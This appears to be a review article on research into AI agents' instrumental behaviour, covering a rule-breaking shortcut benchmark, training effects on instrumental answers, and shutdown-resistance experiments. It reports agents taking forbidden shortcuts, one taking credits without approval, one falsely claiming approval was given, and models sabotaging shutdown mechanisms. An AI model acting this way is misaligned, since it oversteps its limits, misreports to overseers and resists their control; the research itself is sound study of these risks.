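| A | no | baseline | 4 |
| B | no | the agent is watched | 6 |
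| C | the policy is vague | | 14 |
| D | no | success is critical | 4 |
| E | no | success is critical, with existential framing | 3 |
| F | yes | the shortcut is useful | 17 |
| G | yes | the shortcut is useless | 1 |
| H | no | the official route is blocked | 37 |

The comparison between F and G is closest to contingency degradation. Agents are permitted to use the shortcut in both conditions, but it helps with the task only in F. Making the shortcut useless reduced the rate of its use by 7.6 percentage points, from 17 runs to 1. If agents used it only because it was there, or because they tend to try every permitted tool, they should have used it about equally often in both conditions.

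Comparing A with H gives evidence about willingness to break rules, which F and G alone cannot give because the shortcut was allowed in both. Blocking the official route raised the rate of forbidden shortcuts by 15.7 percentage points, from 4 runs to 37. The size of this effect depends on how easy the shortcut is in these tasks, since the agent in H still needs to be able to get past the obstacle. In more than 80% of runs in H, agents did not use the shortcut.

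Telling agents that success was critical did not change how often they took the shortcut (4 runs in both A and D), and existential framing lowered the rate by 0.5 points. These results are only weak evidence against instrumental choice, because even an agent that wanted the goal more would gain little from the shortcut when the official route was open. In those conditions, agents succeeded by the official route in 95.7% of runs, so the shortcut could raise the chance of success by at most about 0.04.

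Suppose an agent values success at 1 and counts breaking the rule as a loss of 0.2. When the official route is open, the shortcut gains the agent at most 0.04, so it shouldn't take the shortcut. Doubling the value of success raises that gain to 0.08, which is still less than the loss. When the official route is blocked, the shortcut gains the agent up to 1, so it should take the shortcut. When the agent has permission, it breaks no rule, so even a small gain justifies the shortcut. This agent would avoid the shortcut in A and D, and in G, where the shortcut gains it nothing, but would take it in F and H. The benchmark's rates follow the same pattern, with few shortcuts in A, D and G and more in F and H. None of the eight conditions raises the stakes while the official route is blocked, so the benchmark can't show whether stakes matter.

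A vague policy raised the rate by 4.8 points, so some of the behaviour probably comes from agents reading unclear rules in whatever way suits the task.

### What the agents did before taking a shortcut

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also had three language models review the record of each of the 86 runs. In 83 of them, the review supported the conclusion that the agent took a shortcut to complete the task. Of those 83 runs, the agent connected the shortcut to the task in its own text in 78, had tried the official route first in 74, and had opened a policy or other document that set out the limits in 69. People haven't validated these classifications, and opening a document doesn't show that the agent understood it.

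The scoring program seems to have misclassified the other three runs. In two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed the official route with H in force and declined to tamper, but its commands for reading files contained a word that the program treated as a sign of writing. Leaving out those two runs would reduce the effect of blocking the official route from 15.7 to 14.8 points.

In the budget task, two agents responded differently to the same obstacle. After scaling its services down, the team was still 500 credits short, and its request for an extension would take too long. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished because transfers from other teams needed the finance department's approval. GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and said that finance could reconcile the transfer later.

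Some agents also gave inaccurate accounts of what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash said finance had approved a transfer when it hadn't. Such a statement could be a deliberate lie or a careless summary. The researchers found no evidence of coherent strategic planning against the user.

A smaller follow-up used only the two Gemini models and the three tasks with the most shortcuts. With the official route blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 in each of three variations, in which the prompt included a general reminder to report obstacles, the prompt spelled out the specific rule, or the agents could complete the task officially by recording what had blocked them. Gemini 3.1 Pro responded more strongly than Gemini 3 Flash. With the reminder, for example, Pro went from taking the shortcut in 7 of 9 runs to none, and Flash from 6 of 9 to 4.

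The reminder left the shortcut as useful as before, so usefulness isn't the only thing that matters. In the calculation above, the reminder made breaking the rule count more heavily against the shortcut, while an official way to report the obstacle reduced what the shortcut could add.

### Two models and three tasks

Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, and together they account for 57 of the 86 cases. The other eight models took it in 29 of 1,344 runs (2.2%), and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never did. Across all models, 73 of the 86 cases occurred in the budget, rollout and virtual machine tasks.

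The gap between the Gemini models and the others is 14.8 percentage points. To check how much it depends on particular tasks, the researchers repeatedly drew seven tasks at random from the original seven, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the gap each time, and 95% of the values lay between 5.2 and 26.6 points. Leaving out any single task gave a gap between 10.1 and 17.0 points, so no one task accounts for it. But these checks only reuse the benchmark's tasks and models, so they can't establish how other Gemini models would behave, or whether the same models would take shortcuts in unfamiliar kinds of work.

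The overall rate of 5.1% generalises even less. It is an average over conditions the researchers designed, and a benchmark with more blocked routes or fewer Gemini models would have a different average. It therefore doesn't estimate the chance that a deployed agent will break a rule. The differences between conditions are more informative because each comparison holds the models and tasks constant. However, the difference between F and G is based on only 16 runs, too few to show whether it holds for each model separately.

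Agents might also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. The researchers found only 11 runs in which an agent clearly mentioned this possibility, and the agent didn't take the shortcut in 10 of them. But an agent could suspect a test without mentioning it. The tasks were also short, and nothing the agents did affected real people.

### How the rate changed during training

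*Instrumental Choices* tested finished models. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) instead tested one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training, to see whether reinforcement learning made it more inclined to pursue convergent instrumental goals. Some writers expect this effect because reinforcement learning rewards models for getting results.

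The model went through three training stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation, it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers, for example by running code the model wrote or comparing the model's result with the correct one.

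InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025, has 76 items describing situations in which a model might evade shutdown, hack a computer system, copy itself, hide unwanted behaviour, pretend to be aligned with its users' aims, or deceive someone. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour. Answers that scored 0.5 or more counted as instrumental.

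| Point in training | Instrumental answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After preference optimisation | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| RLVR, step 1,375 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The rate rose early and then fell below its starting point. Most of the rise came before any reinforcement learning, and the peak is one of several readings that fluctuate between 34% and 46%. The decline after step 200 is steadier.

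A drop as large as the one from 25.0% to 11.8% would be unlikely if training had no effect. Between the two points, 13 items went from instrumental to not instrumental and 3 went the other way. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The paper also reports p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least this large if training had no effect. The abstract lists 0.015 for one statistical test and 0.03 for another, while the body lists 0.009 and 0.02 for what appear to be the same tests. This discrepancy is a reason for caution about the paper's figures, but it doesn't change the conclusion much.

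The scoring is a more serious problem. Alparslan and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the same answers, and its labels matched GPT-4o's yes-or-no labels 68.75% of the time on average. They matched only 55.26% of the time at step 200, where the rate was highest, and 88.16% of the time for the final model. Alparslan and colleagues interpret the higher agreement as a sign that the final model's answers are easier to classify.

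Agreement between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash may have risen at the end only because Gemini scored every answer at zero while GPT-4o found fewer instrumental answers. For the final model, they agreed on 88.16% of answers, exactly the share that GPT-4o did not label instrumental. After supervised fine-tuning, they agreed on 75%, and GPT-4o labelled 25% instrumental. The average difference between their scores also equals GPT-4o's own average score at both points, as it would if Gemini's scores were all zero. In that case, Gemini's scores would not independently support the drop in instrumental answers. Having people score a sample of the answers would help settle this.

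Alparslan and colleagues also checked whether the wording of the items could explain the trend. Some prompts openly invite bad behaviour, such as one that asks for steps that people "may not immediately notice". Such features explained about 15% of the variation in scores. The items were the same at every point in training, so their wording alone can't produce a trend, but the model's response to such wording may have changed. The researchers also removed a pattern in the scores associated with harmful wording, and the average score stayed the same to three decimal places at all 16 points. Such an exact match suggests that the method could not have changed the averages in any case.

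The rate also dropped in a larger model from the same family, OLMo-3-32B-Think, from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end of training. The researchers tested it only at those two points. Seventeen items changed from instrumental to not instrumental, and 7 changed the other way. This is weaker evidence of a drop than the smaller model's 13 and 3.

At most, then, we can conclude that reinforcement learning on checkable problems doesn't always make a model write more instrumental answers. Solving a maths problem gives a model little reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown, so training on long tasks where such behaviour helps might give different results. InstrumentalEval also records what a model says it would do, without changing the value of the goal or the usefulness of the act. A model whose rate falls may have become less inclined to choose such means, or just less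 likely to write about them. Running something like conditions F and G at each point in training would better test whether the model's inclination to choose them had changed.

### Why do some models resist shutdown?

An agent that resists shutdown may have survival as a goal, or it may resist only so that it can finish its task. Similarly, a robot may charge its battery because a full battery is its goal, or because it needs the power to deliver a parcel.

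Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message saying that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the researchers ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, and some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

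In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda looked into why models resisted shutdown in Palisade's experiment. They rebuilt the experiment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem and so let the shutdown happen. Looking at a file first, or trying to submit its answers early, counted as a failure. Their failure rates therefore include behavior other than sabotage and can't be compared directly with Palisade's.

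| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| Told the same, and that it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Asked to shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

In the runs where the model failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to find a way to complete its task or save its progress. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the model had two conflicting instructions and no clear indication of which took priority. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

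Their changes work much like the two animal tests. The resistance stops when the model is told that shutdown takes precedence, which makes finishing the maths problems count for less. It also stops when the shutdown is moved to the end, because avoiding it no longer helps with the problems. A model that had survival as a goal in itself should have resisted in both cases, and most of all when it expected to be wiped. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate under those conditions is probably below about 0.3%.

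These results are strong evidence against survival as a final goal in this experiment, but if anything they support resistance as a *means*, because the model resisted when doing so was useful for the task and stopped when it wasn't. Palisade's researchers also attribute much of the behaviour to something like a drive to complete tasks. Ambiguous instructions therefore explain why the model gave the maths problems priority, while instrumental reasoning explains why a model with that priority would interfere with a shutdown.

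The two groups disagree about how reliably clear instructions work. Palisade still found some resistance after clarifying its instructions. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their version of the experiment, it worked less well than their own. According to *The Law of Stop*, models were also more likely to resist when the command to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. A simple version of the ambiguity account doesn't easily explain this, since an instruction from the developer should have made the priority clearer. A wish to survive wouldn't explain it either, because moving the instruction doesn't change what shutdown would do to the model.

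A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post thinks they miss the main concern. The commenter argues that the model recognised that avoiding shutdown would help, but for now gives more weight to explicit instructions. Developers can't write an instruction against every harmful act that might be useful, the commenter adds, and training on longer tasks may strengthen instrumental reasoning. Another commenter answers that avoiding shutdown for the sake of one particular task differs from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the experiment provides no evidence of such a tendency. The first replies that an agent doesn't need a separate tendency, because it can repeat the same reasoning in every task that shutdown would interfere with.

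They agree about what happened and disagree about what to expect elsewhere. The experiment supports the second commenter about Gemini 2.5 Pro after it had finished its task, when it showed no sign of resisting. The first commenter's concern is about tasks that never quite finish and instructions that don't mention shutdown, and 7% compliance without an advance instruction makes that a reasonable concern. (The model's reasoning often suggested that it took the shutdown message for part of a puzzle, which makes all these figures less informative about real shutdowns.)

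*ShutdownMod* (2026) tests seven models on more ordinary work, adding shutdown requests to software engineering tasks from three datasets. It tests whether an agent complies with a request it has received, but not whether it would try to prevent anyone from making one. It also tests only goals given in the prompt. A model that acquired a different goal in training might resist more, and one suggestion for future work is to test models that researchers have deliberately trained to have bad goals.

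### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

The tests described so far examine one act at a time. Other researchers have tried to measure how far a system's behaviour as a whole serves a goal. Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed one such measure in 2024. It is roughly how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume it pursues a certain goal than if we assume it chooses at random.

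The measure depends on which situations we include. Suppose a robot has four options and always charges when its battery is low. Someone guessing at random will predict its choice a quarter of the time, while someone who assumes its goal is to deliver parcels will predict it every time. But a robot with a fixed link from low battery to charging would get the same score. The measure can distinguish the two robots only if we include situations where charging doesn't help, such as when a parcel is due in an hour.

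Failure is also ambiguous, because an agent may pursue a goal but lack the ability to reach it. If the delivery robot takes the wrong road, delivering the parcel may not be its goal, or it may be unable to read a map. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) deals with this by first testing what a language-model agent can do on a grid. The researchers then change the layout without making the task harder or easier. An agent that pursues the goal should do about as well as before, while one that has learned a particular pattern of moves may not. Further tests give the agent several goals, some of which matter only as steps towards others.

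The same paper uses *probes*, simple programs for reading a piece of information from the model's internal activity. If a probe can recover facts relevant to the goal before the model has written any reasoning, the model has at least represented them by then. Behaviour alone can't establish this, but a model can contain information that it doesn't use. To show that the model uses the information, one would also have to change it inside the model and see whether the model's choice changed, which is the same kind of test as devaluation.

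### From the laboratory to real agents

In less controlled settings, evidence about agents' motives comes mostly from records of what they did and wrote. For example, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that these agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

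Results from controlled experiments may not carry over to ordinary use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of dangerous properties in AI systems. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, covered the whole of that property, and would generalise to real use. They judged the evidence to be "weakly plausible" both for self-preservation and for agency, which includes autonomy and the ability to handle complex goals. The label describes the quality and direction of the evidence and isn't an estimate of probability.

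None of the 19 studies scored highly on how well its results generalise to real use. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about the models in *Instrumental Choices* or newer ones. The researchers also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking results over experiments that found nothing.

Better experiments can close only part of this gap. Uuk and colleagues point out that researchers may be unable to run fully realistic tests of the most dangerous properties responsibly. An experimenter can give an agent a real budget task with a real shortcut and accept that 500 credits may be misplaced, but can't let an agent try to escape human control to study why it would.
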